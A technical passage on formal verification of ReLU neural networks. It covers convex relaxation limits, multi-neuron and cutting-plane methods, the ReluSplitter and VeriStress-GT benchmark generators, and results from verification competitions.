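| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the true robust error is at most 13.48%, but LP-ALL, the best triangle-based method, could not prove a bound below 26.41%. At least 12.9% of the test images were therefore robust but could not be proven so by LP-ALL. Across all seven results for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, LP-ALL closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between the greedy method and PGD.

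Another experiment measured the largest box each method could prove safe. It covered only ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL took so much computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest change for which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the size that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. PGD could have missed closer counterexamples, which would account for part of the gap, so the exact solver's results are stronger evidence that the relaxation is too loose.

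The barrier mattered much less for networks trained on relaxed bounds. In the last row of the table, LP-ALL is within three percentage points of the exact answer.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The framework leaves room for a tighter relaxation, because the triangle uses only the range of the weighted sum and ignores the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, still relaxes one neuron at a time, but over the whole box of its inputs.

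The maximum of two numbers shows the difference. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + c, where c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The weighted sum x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle gives c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this permits c = 1/2 and an output x₂ + c of 1.5, although the maximum of x₁ and x₂ never exceeds 1. Relaxing c over both inputs gives two upper bounds, c ≤ x₁ and c ≤ 1 − x₂, whose average is the triangle's upper line. The second bound gives x₂ + c ≤ 1, which is exact.

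The drawback is that the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with two inputs needs two, but one with ten can need as many as 1,260. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by solving a looser problem and then finding the inequality that its solution violates most. This search takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add inequalities only as it needs them.

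They tested the idea on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, leaving out misclassified ones. FastC2V adds the new inequalities to DeepPoly, a linear bound propagation method similar to CROWN, and OptC2V adds them to a linear program over the triangles. The comparison also included kPoly, which relaxes small groups of neurons together. The two networks below are fully connected and take their names from their depth and width, and the times are averages per image:

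| Method | 6×200: images proved | 6×200: time | 9×200: images proved | 9×200: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 292 | 2.4 s | 259 | 5.6 s |
| Linear program over triangles | 344 | 218 s | 307 | 2,825 s |
| FastC2V | 477 | 25 s | 392 | 57 s |
| OptC2V | 601 | 403 s | 528 | 3,451 s |
| kPoly | 574 | – | 506 | – |
| Images that survived an attack | 901 | – | 911 | – |

FastC2V proved more images than the linear program over triangles in a small fraction of the time. That linear program represents the barrier, so FastC2V exceeded it without considering neurons jointly. The kPoly results come from other machines, on which kPoly averaged between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image. OptC2V still could not prove about 300 of the images that survived the attack on the 6×200 network, although some of them may have had counterexamples that the attack missed.

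This approach does not help with the mirrored pairs, because each of those neurons has only one input, t, and relaxing the neuron over that input gives the triangle again.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

A multi-neuron relaxation puts several outputs into the same inequality. For a mirrored pair, the joint hull gives a − b = t, and the proof follows immediately. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) points out that k-ReLU, the method behind kPoly, groups only unstable neurons. The network for the maximum of two numbers has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU still gives an upper bound of 1.5.

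Computing the joint hulls takes a lot of computation, and there are many possible groups of neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation by approximating the hulls, and verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, extended Marabou to relax only a few neurons jointly. Their program ranks unstable neurons by a score adapted from a method for choosing splits, then picks two or three from one layer. It relaxes the rest of the network's neurons separately.

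The group has to be small because of how the constraints multiply. Each neuron in a group of d can enter an inequality with coefficient −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the combinations that involve fewer than two neurons, there are

3^d − 2d − 1

sets of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each one, the program optimises the constant term, and does so again for every combination of the neurons' states.

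Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of Marabou on 344 robustness queries, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Relaxing each neuron separately solved 202, and adding joint constraints for selected neurons raised this to 301. Applying joint constraints to nearly all the neurons solved only 94, because most runs spent too long computing them. However, on one network with multiplication and softmax operations, this third version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for separate relaxation. The tighter bounds can be worth the extra computation, but it is hard to predict when. On many easy queries, separate relaxation was fastest because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

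### Cutting planes

Another way to restore the lost information starts from an exact description of the network. Each unstable neuron gets a variable s that equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us and y ≤ z − l(1 − s) then describe the ReLU exactly. The result is a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle.

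A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxed set without removing any whole-number solution. General-purpose MIP solvers generate many of them. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that such a solver could settle some instances quickly, sometimes without branching, even though leading neural network verifiers timed out on them. The solver was slow on large networks, but its cuts captured dependence between neurons that the verifiers left out.

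GCP-CROWN combines a MIP solver with linear bound propagation. The solver, with its branching switched off, generates cuts on CPUs, and each cut can involve neurons from any layers. Linear bound propagation and branching run on a GPU and use the cuts as they arrive. GCP-CROWN solved every instance of the oval20 benchmark, in less than five seconds on average, and twice as many instances of the harder oval21 benchmark as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

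The MIP solver remained the weak point, since on a large network it might produce no cuts before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, took cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the search proves the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which gives the cut

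s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, this one can remove real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour the verifier has already proved safe. The search can use the cut in every other case, including those where it hasn't split on either neuron. The program also tries to drop neurons that weren't needed for the proof, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more combinations. Zhou and colleagues obtained hundreds of useful cuts this way, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks too large for the MIP-based method. They built the technique into α,β-CROWN.

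Cuts of this kind would not help a verifier with the mirrored pairs. The search cannot settle any case until it has split all k pairs, so each cut excludes only one of the 2^k combinations. Adding the constraint that exactly one neuron in each pair is active, s_a + s_b = 1, still leaves the bound at −k/2, because the relaxation permits a = 0 and b = 1/2 when t = 0 and both state variables are 1/2. To settle the problem, a constraint has to connect the neurons' outputs to their input.

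### What no convex relaxation can do alone

Joint constraints can get past the barrier, but Mao and colleagues proved that relaxing more neurons together does not make splitting unnecessary. They considered a relaxation stronger than any practical one, which takes the exact convex hull of each entire layer, given the set of values it receives from the layer before. For any error T, they constructed a ReLU network for which this relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the network's true minimum. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

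The construction needs only one input, x, in [−1, 1]. The first layer outputs p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (p, q) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The next layers compute

|p − 1| + |q − 1/2|,

which is never less than 1/2 on this path. But the convex hull of the path includes the point (1, 1/2), halfway between its ends, where the expression is 0. The bound is therefore at least 1/2 too low, and multiplying the output by 2T makes the error at least T.

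The hull of the first layer is as tight as a convex set can be, but it includes points that the network never reaches. The error arises because later layers take the whole hull as their input. Relaxing several layers together removes the error for this network, but Mao and colleagues extended the theorem to relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole. Their proof adds layers that pass values on unchanged until the part that creates the bend and the part that uses it are too far apart for one joint hull to cover both. The hull of the entire network would give exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original verification problem.

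Splitting removes the obstacle. In the example, splitting on q leaves two straight segments, each of which is convex. Mao and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, branch and bound with whole-layer hulls needs no more cases than branch and bound that stops only when every neuron is stable, and it can need far fewer. To find the exact maximum of d numbers, a search that relaxes each neuron separately needs 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for d = 20, while a search with whole-layer hulls needs one.

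This comparison counts cases, not the time spent on each. Shmuel and Katz used their joint constraints only for the bounds before the first split. For the rest of the search they went back to relaxing neurons separately, because recomputing the joint constraints after every split would have taken too long.

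## Making an existing instance harder by adding unstable neurons

Mirrored pairs are hard for a verifier because relaxing the two neurons separately loses the simple linear relation between them. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, inserts such pairs into trained networks without changing what the networks compute. It takes an instance that verifiers can solve and returns a harder one with the same answer. It needs no training data and takes less than five seconds per instance. Distillation-based generators such as GDVB train new networks instead, so the answer to each new instance has to be found again.

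### The construction

ReluSplitter works on one layer at a time, in four steps:

1. It passes the input set through the network, using intervals or a tighter method, to get a range [l, u] for the weighted sum z of each neuron in the layer.
2. It chooses which neurons to split. By default it takes the stably active ones, whose ranges are entirely positive.
3. For each chosen neuron it picks an offset τ strictly between l and u, and two positive scaling factors p and q.
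4. It replaces the neuron with two unstable neurons, a and b, and a third neuron, m, in a new layer, which recombines them.

The three new neurons are

a = ReLU(p(z − τ)), b = ReLU(−q(z − τ)), m = ReLU(a/p − b/q + τ).

Since z lies between l and u, z − τ lies between l − τ, which is negative, and u − τ, which is positive. Both a and b are therefore unstable, whatever the scaling factors are.

To see that m always equals the original neuron's output, consider the sign of z − τ:

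- If z is greater than τ, then a = p(z − τ) and b = 0. The sum inside m is (z − τ) + τ = z.
- If z is less than τ, then a = 0 and b = −q(z − τ), which is positive. Dividing b by q and subtracting it gives z − τ again, so the sum is z.
- If z equals τ, both neurons output 0 and the sum is τ, which is z.

The two neurons can't both be active, because their weighted sums have opposite signs. For every z, m computes ReLU(z), as the original neuron did, so the two networks agree on every input, including inputs outside the box. The range [l, u] matters only for making the pair unstable.

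The outputs of neurons that ReluSplitter does not split also pass through the new layer. Each output gets a forwarding neuron with a weight of 1 on that output and 0 on all others. The output is never negative, so the extra ReLU does not change it. Splitting r neurons in a layer of k produces a layer of k + r neurons followed by a layer of k. Splitting ten neurons in the same layer therefore adds only one layer to the network.

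Stably active neurons are the default because they usually matter more to the property than inactive ones, yet the verifier doesn't need to split on them. A pair that feeds a permanently inactive neuron m would often make the instance no harder, because the verifier can ignore the pair as long as it can still show that m is inactive and therefore outputs 0.

### The example with range [3, 7]

The first neuron in Li and Nguyen's small network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), and its weighted sum lies in [3, 7]. With τ = 4.5 and both scaling factors equal to 1, the replacement is

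a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5), m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

At the input (2, 1), the original neuron outputs 4. In the new network, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so m is also 4. At (4, 2), a is 2.5 and b is 0, and both networks give 7.

The weighted sum of a ranges over [−1.5, 2.5] and that of b over [−2.5, 1.5], so both are unstable, and the network now has four unstable neurons instead of two. Exactly one of a and b is active, except on the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, where both are inactive. Away from the boundary, at most eight combinations of states are therefore possible. Li and Nguyen overstate the increase by counting 2⁴ = 16 combinations, up from 2² = 4. As with the mirrored pairs, splitting on a also settles b if the verifier recomputes its ranges.

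The extra split still does not help solve the original problem, because it cuts the box along the line x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, where the network's function has no bend.

### What happens to the bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the same final bound on the split network as on the original. It puts a in [0, 2.5] and b in [0, 1.5], so m lies between 0 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 3 and 2.5 − 0 + 4.5 = 7, which is the original range. The same cancellation happens for any offset and any scaling factors, so later layers receive the same intervals as before.

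Methods that track dependence on the input do lose something. Before the split, a verifier knew that the neuron's output was exactly x₁ + x₂ + 1. After the split, it has one triangle for a and another for b. At the offset, where both weighted sums are 0, each triangle allows an output of up to

1.5 × 2.5 / 4 = 0.9375.

Setting a to its highest value and b to 0 gives m = 5.4375, and the reverse gives m = 3.5625. The true value is 4.5, so the relaxation leaves an error band 1.875 wide. The band narrows towards both ends of the range and vanishes at 3 and 7, so the overall interval doesn't change.

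Suppose a later layer computes m − x₁ − x₂. The true value is always 1, and linear bounds on the original network give exactly 1. On the split network, the triangle relaxations allow any value from 0.0625 to 1.9375 when x₁ + x₂ = 3.5. To show that the value stays below 1.5, a verifier now has to split the problem into cases.

In general, the width of the band at the offset is

2(τ − l)(u − τ)/(u − l).

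The band is widest when τ is in the middle of the range, where it is half as wide as the range. For [3, 7] the maximum is 2, so the example comes close to it. ReluSplitter picks the offset for a stable neuron at random. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average band is a third as wide as the range, or about 1.33 here.

The scaling factors don't affect this calculation, because multiplying a weighted sum by p stretches its triangle by p, and m then divides by p. Li and Nguyen note that scaling can loosen some other kinds of relaxation, but ReluSplitter has no systematic way to exploit this. It draws the factors at random from a range that avoids large rounding errors.

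Linear bound propagation can give looser bounds than the triangle relaxation because it uses only one lower line for each neuron. If the lower line for a has slope 0, the lower bound on m is still 3. With slope 1, it falls to 2l − τ = 1.5. For a neuron with range [0.5, 4.5] and τ = 2, slope 1 gives a lower bound of −1, which makes m itself appear unstable. A verifier that optimises its slopes or also keeps the interval bounds can avoid this.

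ReluSplitter's pairs loosen the bounds because their neurons switch in opposite directions. The relaxation replaces an exact linear relation with two separate approximations, whose errors no longer have to cancel. Adding an unstable neuron does not by itself loosen the relaxation. For example, if a generator replaced an unstable neuron ReLU(z) with ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z), the network would have one more unstable neuron, but the two triangles would add up to the original one.

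How much this matters depends on the margin. Suppose 20 split neurons, each with the range and offset of the example, feed into the margin with a weight of 0.05 each. The lower bound can fall by up to 20 × 0.05 × 0.9375, or about 0.94. The full loss occurs only if some input puts every neuron at its offset at once. If the original lower bound on the margin was 1, the verifier still proves the property without splitting, but if it was 0.5, the verifier may have to search through many cases, which can make the instance intractable.

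### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. The outputs of one filter form a channel and share one constant term, so ReluSplitter can't choose a different offset for each position. It replaces the filter with two filters, corresponding to a and b, and adds a third that recombines their outputs position by position. The proof above applies at each position separately, so the channel is unchanged.

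The shared offset limits how many positions can become unstable. If three positions have ranges [1, 4], [2, 6] and [5, 9], an offset of 3 destabilises the first two. At the third, z − 3 lies between 2 and 6, so a is always active and b is always inactive. An offset of 5.5 would destabilise the second and third, but no offset lies in all three ranges. ReluSplitter uses a sliding window to find the values that lie in the most ranges, then picks one of them.

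### The experiment

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on instances from four competition benchmarks. Besides ACAS Xu, these were MNIST_FC, which has three fully connected digit classifiers, and Oval21 and SRI_ResNet, which have convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 images. Li and Nguyen kept only instances that the verifiers could solve within a short time limit, 60 seconds for ACAS Xu and 120 seconds for the others. They then split the stably active neurons in the first ReLU layer of the fully connected networks and every filter in the first ReLU layer of the convolutional ones. The verifiers had three times the original limit to solve the new instances. Marabou and nnenum ran only on the fully connected networks because they often time out on convolutional ones.

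A split network is larger as well as less stable, and size alone can slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control for each instance. It replaces the same neurons with the same number of new ones, but computes

ReLU(sz) + ReLU((1 − s)z), with s chosen at random between 0 and 1.

The two weighted sums always have the same sign as z, so if the original neuron was stable, both new ones are too. This gives a clean comparison for the fully connected networks, but a less exact one for the convolutional networks, because splitting a whole filter also duplicates positions that were already unstable.

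Li and Nguyen repeated each run five times with different random seeds and used the median time. They define slowdown as the new time divided by the original time, minus 1, so a slowdown of 1 means the verifier took twice as long. The net slowdown is the split version's slowdown minus the control's.

| Benchmark (originals) | Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Net, mean | Net, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
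| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MNIST_FC (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 11.54 | 0.02 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 5.82 | 0.73 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 5.28 | 0.25 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 5.91 | 3.01 |
| Oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 1.86 | 0.79 |
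| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 8.72 | 1.49 |
| SRI_ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The mean and median slowdowns differ greatly. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST_FC, the mean net slowdown is 11.54x but the median is 0.02x, so at least half the instances hardly slowed down. The largest slowdown, 148.78x before subtracting the control, contributes nearly a third of the sum used to compute the mean. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to instances so easy that most of the running time is spent loading software and reading files. Margins large enough to absorb the looser bounds could also produce low medians, and the published times are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

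The size of the slowdown also depends on how long the original took. With a limit of 360 seconds, an instance that originally took 100 seconds can't show a slowdown above 2.6x, even if the new version would have run for days. An instance that originally took one second can reach 359x. Timeouts are a useful second measure for this reason. All four verifiers had solved all 41 MNIST_FC originals, and on the split versions they timed out as follows:

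| Verifier | Timeouts out of 41 | Mean net slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 5.28x |
| nnenum | 1 | 5.91x |
| α,β-CROWN | 3 | 11.54x |
| Marabou | 13 | 5.82x |

α,β-CROWN had the largest mean slowdown, and Marabou's was about the same as nnenum's. Marabou did far worse than the others on timeouts. Nguyen is also one of NeuralSAT's developers, but the results don't always favour NeuralSAT, which timed out on many split Oval21 instances that α,β-CROWN solved. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, so Li and Nguyen suggest that the verifiers' different branching strategies are a likely reason.

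The ACAS Xu slowdowns are much smaller, probably partly because these networks have only five inputs, and a verifier can divide the input ranges into smaller boxes instead of splitting on neurons. Once a box is small enough that a neuron's range no longer includes τ, the pair is stable throughout the box.

For Oval21 and SRI_ResNet, Li and Nguyen reran the 55 split instances on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, with a new limit of 20 minutes. Only seven were solved. The new limit was a little over three times the 360 seconds that the split instances had been given before. Li and Nguyen describe it as ten times longer, which is true only relative to the 120-second limit for the original instances. The rerun is still good evidence that the split instances are much harder, since the originals had all been solved within two minutes.

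The control matters most on SRI_ResNet. α,β-CROWN's mean slowdown there was 3.05x on the controls, about half of its slowdown on the split versions, and it timed out on some controls whose original and split versions it solved quickly. Adding a layer can evidently slow down this verifier even without the opposed pairs, so the net figure for this benchmark is a rough estimate at best. Marabou, by contrast, solved the MNIST_FC controls faster than the originals. nnenum sometimes crashed on split networks even though it handled both the original and the control, which suggests a bug that the standard benchmarks had not exposed.

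### Results in the competitions

Li and Nguyen entered ReluSplitter instances based on ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The collection contains both original and split networks, so its solve rates don't measure performance on split networks alone.

In 2025 the benchmark didn't receive enough votes for the regular track. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances (77.7%), PyRAT 77 (35.0%) and nnenum 24 (10.9%). No other tool solved more than six, and the results for this benchmark don't include NeuralSAT.

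In 2026 it moved to the regular track with 120 instances, 96 UNSAT and 24 SAT. These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues give:

| Tool | Proofs (of 96) | Counterexamples (of 24) | Solved (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 108 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 52 |
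| n2v | 9 | 24 | 33 |

α,β-CROWN's rise from 77.7% to 100% is not a measure of progress, because the two years used different instances. The time limits probably differed too. In 2026 they averaged 180 seconds. In 2025, if the benchmark kept to the competition's six-hour cap, its 220 instances can't have averaged more than 98 seconds each.

The 120 instances are also less varied than their number suggests. They use 104 networks but only 20 properties, which would fit one original and five split versions of each problem. A tool that solves one version may well solve the others, so a difference of 12 solved instances between two tools could come from only two underlying problems.

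ReluSplitter makes proofs harder to find, but a false property that was easy to attack remains easy to attack. In the SAT column, SuperSimple and n2v found all 24 counterexamples, although they proved few of the true properties. Splitting a neuron doesn't change which inputs are counterexamples, and an attack runs the network without computing bounds. Splitting also leaves the gradients unchanged, except exactly at an offset.

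SuperSimple never splits, yet it proved 28 instances. If only 16 of the 96 UNSAT instances are originals, as the pattern above would imply, it proved at least 12 split versions with a single round of bounds. For those properties, the added error was too small to prevent a proof.

### Can a verifier undo the split?

The most serious objection to these instances is that their difficulty may be easy to remove. The weights and constant term of neuron b are those of neuron a multiplied by −q/p, so a program could look for pairs of neurons in the same layer whose weights are negative multiples of each other and simplify them before verification starts.

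The simplification rests on an identity that holds for every number v:

ReLU(−v) = ReLU(v) − v.

Let v = p(z − τ), so that a = ReLU(v). Then b = (q/p)(a − v), and the sum inside m becomes

a/p − b/q + τ = a/p − (a − v)/p + τ = v/p + τ = z.

Now a and b have dropped out, and m is the original neuron again. In the example, a − b is x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, and adding 4.5 gives x₁ + x₂ + 1. Once all the pairs in a layer have been removed, the forwarding neurons do nothing and the two layers can be merged back into one.

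A program could find matching neurons very quickly by dividing each neuron's weights and constant term by their overall size, ignoring the sign, and sorting the results so that matches end up next to each other. Rounding may leave the scaled weights in a stored network only approximately proportional. A preprocessor that merged approximate matches would have to account for this error, or the verifier could prove a property of a slightly different network. The preprocessor could instead leave the network unchanged and give the verifier the equation a/p − b/q = z − τ as an extra constraint, which works here as it does for the mirrored pairs.

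Li and Nguyen don't discuss this possibility, and none of the tool descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 competition reports mentions merging paired neurons. These descriptions are short, so they may leave out merging even if a tool does it. The slowdowns are better evidence that the four verifiers in the experiment didn't merge every pair, since a tool that did would have been working on the original network and should have taken about as long as before. Merging, a faster search or an easier selection of instances could each explain the 2026 solve counts. Running times on matched original and split versions could help identify merging, since a tool that merges should take about as long on both.

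Even if merging became standard, the instances would still test whether a verifier recognises redundant structure and whether its software can handle unfamiliar networks. Without merging, they test how well its bounds and branching work when relaxing neurons separately loses an exact relation between them. Relaxing each pair jointly would also recover that relation, so a more general improvement than a rule written for ReluSplitter can also improve results on these instances.

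Neither version directly tests how a verifier performs on trained networks with many unstable neurons. In those networks, an unstable neuron usually marks a real bend in the function, which algebraic simplification cannot remove. A verifier that fails most ReluSplitter instances could solve all of them by adding the merging rule and still do no better on ordinary networks. This kind of benchmark is therefore most useful alongside others whose difficulty comes from a different source.

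### Preserving an answer without knowing it

Li and Nguyen describe their instances as having verifiable ground truth, but the proof guarantees only that the original and split instances have the same answer. The answer to the split instance is therefore unknown unless the answer to the original is known.

In the experiment, the answers for the original instances came from verifiers that had already solved them. The UNSAT answers are only as reliable as those verifiers, and if an UNSAT answer is wrong, it is also wrong for every split version of that instance. Agreement among several verifiers makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly when they share code for computing bounds.

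The guarantee helps find verifier bugs even when the correct answer is unknown. If a verifier reports UNSAT on one version and SAT on the other, at least one report is wrong, and running the counterexample on both networks will usually show which. Li and Nguyen found no such conflicts. But a verifier that wrongly reports UNSAT on both versions passes this check, and catching that error requires an instance whose answer is known without relying on a verifier.

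## Building robust instances whose proof is known in advance

Someone who designs a network around a proof knows the answer without running a verifier. VeriStress-GT, a program that Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, builds robust instances this way. The builder has a short argument that the margin is positive everywhere on the box, but the verifier receives only the weights and has to find its own proof. That can take a lot of work if the builder's argument relies on a relation that the verifier's bounds discard.

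The program has nine constructors, each of which turns a few settings into an instance with a particular kind of proof. Troxell and colleagues used them to generate 225 instances, all UNSAT. They describe VeriStress-GT as, to their knowledge, the first reusable framework to combine known answers with adjustable difficulty. Earlier benchmarks also had known answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 neural network programs written in C. In several categories, the answers follow from how the programs were built. These programs include 108, half safe and half unsafe, that contain networks with a bounded rate of change. The benchmark is meant for software verifiers, which check a network's code, including its rounding, instead of an idealised mathematical function.

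### Two neurons that differ only in their constant term

The paired-bias constructor builds convolutional networks. At each position of the image, two neurons apply the same filter and so share a response s, but they add different constants, or biases, b and c, with b larger than c. The network then computes the difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c).

The ReLU function never decreases and s + b is larger than s + c, so the difference is never negative. The correct class's score is a positive constant Γ plus the average of these differences over all pairs and positions. Every other class scores 0, so the margin is at least Γ for every input, even those outside the box. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes s, so any convolutional layers can come before the pairs.

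For a worked example, let s lie in [−1, 1] and let the biases be 0.1 and −0.1. The first neuron's input range is [−0.9, 1.1] and the second's is [−1.1, 0.9], so both are unstable. Separate triangles give these limits:

- ReLU(s + 0.1) ≥ max(0, s + 0.1)
- ReLU(s − 0.1) ≤ 0.9(s − 0.1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.45(s + 1)

The lower bound on the difference at a given s is max(0, s + 0.1) − 0.45(s + 1). It falls as s rises from −1 to −0.1 and rises after that, so its minimum is 0 − 0.45 × 0.9 = −0.405, at s = −0.1. The true difference is 0 at that point and is not negative for any s.

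Linear bound propagation uses a single lower line for the first neuron, and gives a bound of −0.9 if the line's slope is 0 or 1. Optimising the slope sets it to 0.45 and raises the bound to −0.405, which is the triangle relaxation's bound, but can't raise it further.

More generally, if s lies in [−S, S] and the biases are Δ and −Δ, with Δ smaller than S, the bound is too low by

(S − Δ)²/(2S).

Bringing the biases closer together makes the true difference smaller and the error larger, up to a limit of S/2.

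The score is an average, so the relaxation errors don't accumulate in the first bound, although Troxell and colleagues list the number of pairs and the image size among the settings that control the accumulated relaxation error. If every pair has the range and biases of the example, the lower bound on the margin is Γ − 0.405 whether there are 32 pairs or 8,192. With Γ = 0.5, a verifier proves the property without splitting.

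The number of pairs matters when Γ is too small for that. Suppose Γ = 0.1 and there are 32 pairs, counting each position separately. Splitting on a pair's first neuron removes that pair's error, because the second neuron is then inactive in one case and bounded tightly enough in the other. But each split raises the average by only 0.405/32, so the verifier has to split 25 pairs before the margin's lower bound becomes positive. If the pairs' responses are independent, this means 2^25 cases, or about 34 million. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional network share inputs, so the real number is probably smaller.

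Troxell and colleagues generated instances with 2 to 32 paired filters, images of 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 positions after the earlier layers, Δ from 0.005 to 0.1 and Γ from 0.001 to 1. Values of Γ near 1 may well produce instances that are easy from the start.

Adding the constraint that the first neuron's output is at least the second's would solve all of these instances without splitting. Mao and colleagues use the same kind of pair for the opposite purpose. They attach two ReLUs with a shared input and different constants to the end of a network to clip its output to its true range. Relaxing the two neurons together keeps the difference of their outputs between zero and the gap between the constants, which gives exact bounds on the clipped output however loose the earlier bounds were.

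### Mutually exclusive activation patterns

The constructor called MEAP, for mutually exclusive activation patterns, also works with pairs, but their weights point in opposite directions. For a pair with weight vector w, let t = w · (x − x₀), which is zero at the centre of the box. The two neurons compute

a = ReLU(γ + t) and b = ReLU(γ − t),

where γ is a positive constant. The pair's score r is the larger of a and b. The correct class's score is the smallest r among all the pairs, and every other class scores 0.

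The proof takes one line. The weighted sums γ + t and γ − t add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. Every pair therefore scores at least γ, and so does their minimum. Since r equals γ + |t|, the margin is lowest at the centre of the box. The name is slightly misleading, because both neurons of a pair are active at the centre, though they can't both be inactive.

t ranges from −R to R over the box, where R is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Both neurons are unstable whenever γ is smaller than R. The 14 MEAP instances have 2 to 128 pairs, ε from 0.05 to 0.5 and γ from 0.00001 to 100.

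Troxell and colleagues explain the difficulty by saying that a relaxation which treats the two neurons independently may allow both outputs to be zero. This is true of intervals, which only record that a and b are each at least 0. It is not true of the full triangle relaxation, in which each output is at least its own weighted sum:

a + b ≥ (γ + t) + (γ − t) = 2γ.

The network computes the larger of the two as r = b + ReLU(a − b). The lower sides of that neuron's triangle give r ≥ b and r ≥ a, so r is at least the average of a and b, which is at least γ. Linear bound propagation can also reach this exact bound, with a slope of 1 for each neuron in the pair and 1/2 for the neuron that computes the maximum. A MEAP network with a single pair would need no splitting.

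Under the triangle relaxation, the loss comes one step later, when the network takes the minimum over pairs. For two pairs it computes

min(r₁, r₂) = r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂).

Let γ = 0.1 and R = 1, and suppose the pairs read different inputs. Both scores lie between 0.1 and 1.1, and the triangles find these limits exactly. The difference r₁ − r₂ then lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line for the last ReLU is (r₁ − r₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting it gives

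min(r₁, r₂) ≥ (r₁ + r₂ − 1)/2 ≥ (0.1 + 0.1 − 1)/2 = −0.4.

The true minimum is 0.1, but the relaxation reaches −0.4 at the centre of the box, where both scores are 0.1 and the last ReLU can output 1/2 instead of 0. Intervals also lose most of their precision here, giving each pair a lower bound of 0 and then the minimum a lower bound of −2.2.

This is the same error that raised the upper bound on the maximum of two numbers from 1 to 1.5, except that here it lowers the lower bound on a minimum. Rewriting the network would not remove it. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. The result also covers the minimum, because changing the signs of the inputs and output turns a maximum into a minimum.

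With more pairs the error grows. If the network takes the minimum in rounds, two scores at a time, and all the pairs read different inputs, each round makes the range of possible values half as wide again. After k rounds the lower bound is

γ + R − 1.5^k R.

In the example this is −1.15 for four pairs and about −6.5 for 32.

The location of the error determines which splits help. With two pairs, one split on the neuron inside the minimum is enough. The minimum is r₂ if r₁ is the larger score, and r₁ otherwise. Both scores have an exact lower bound of 0.1, which proves both cases. Splitting on all four neurons in the pairs does not finish the proof. When each pair has one active and one inactive neuron, both scores lie between 0.2 and 1.1, and the lower bound on their minimum is still 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25.

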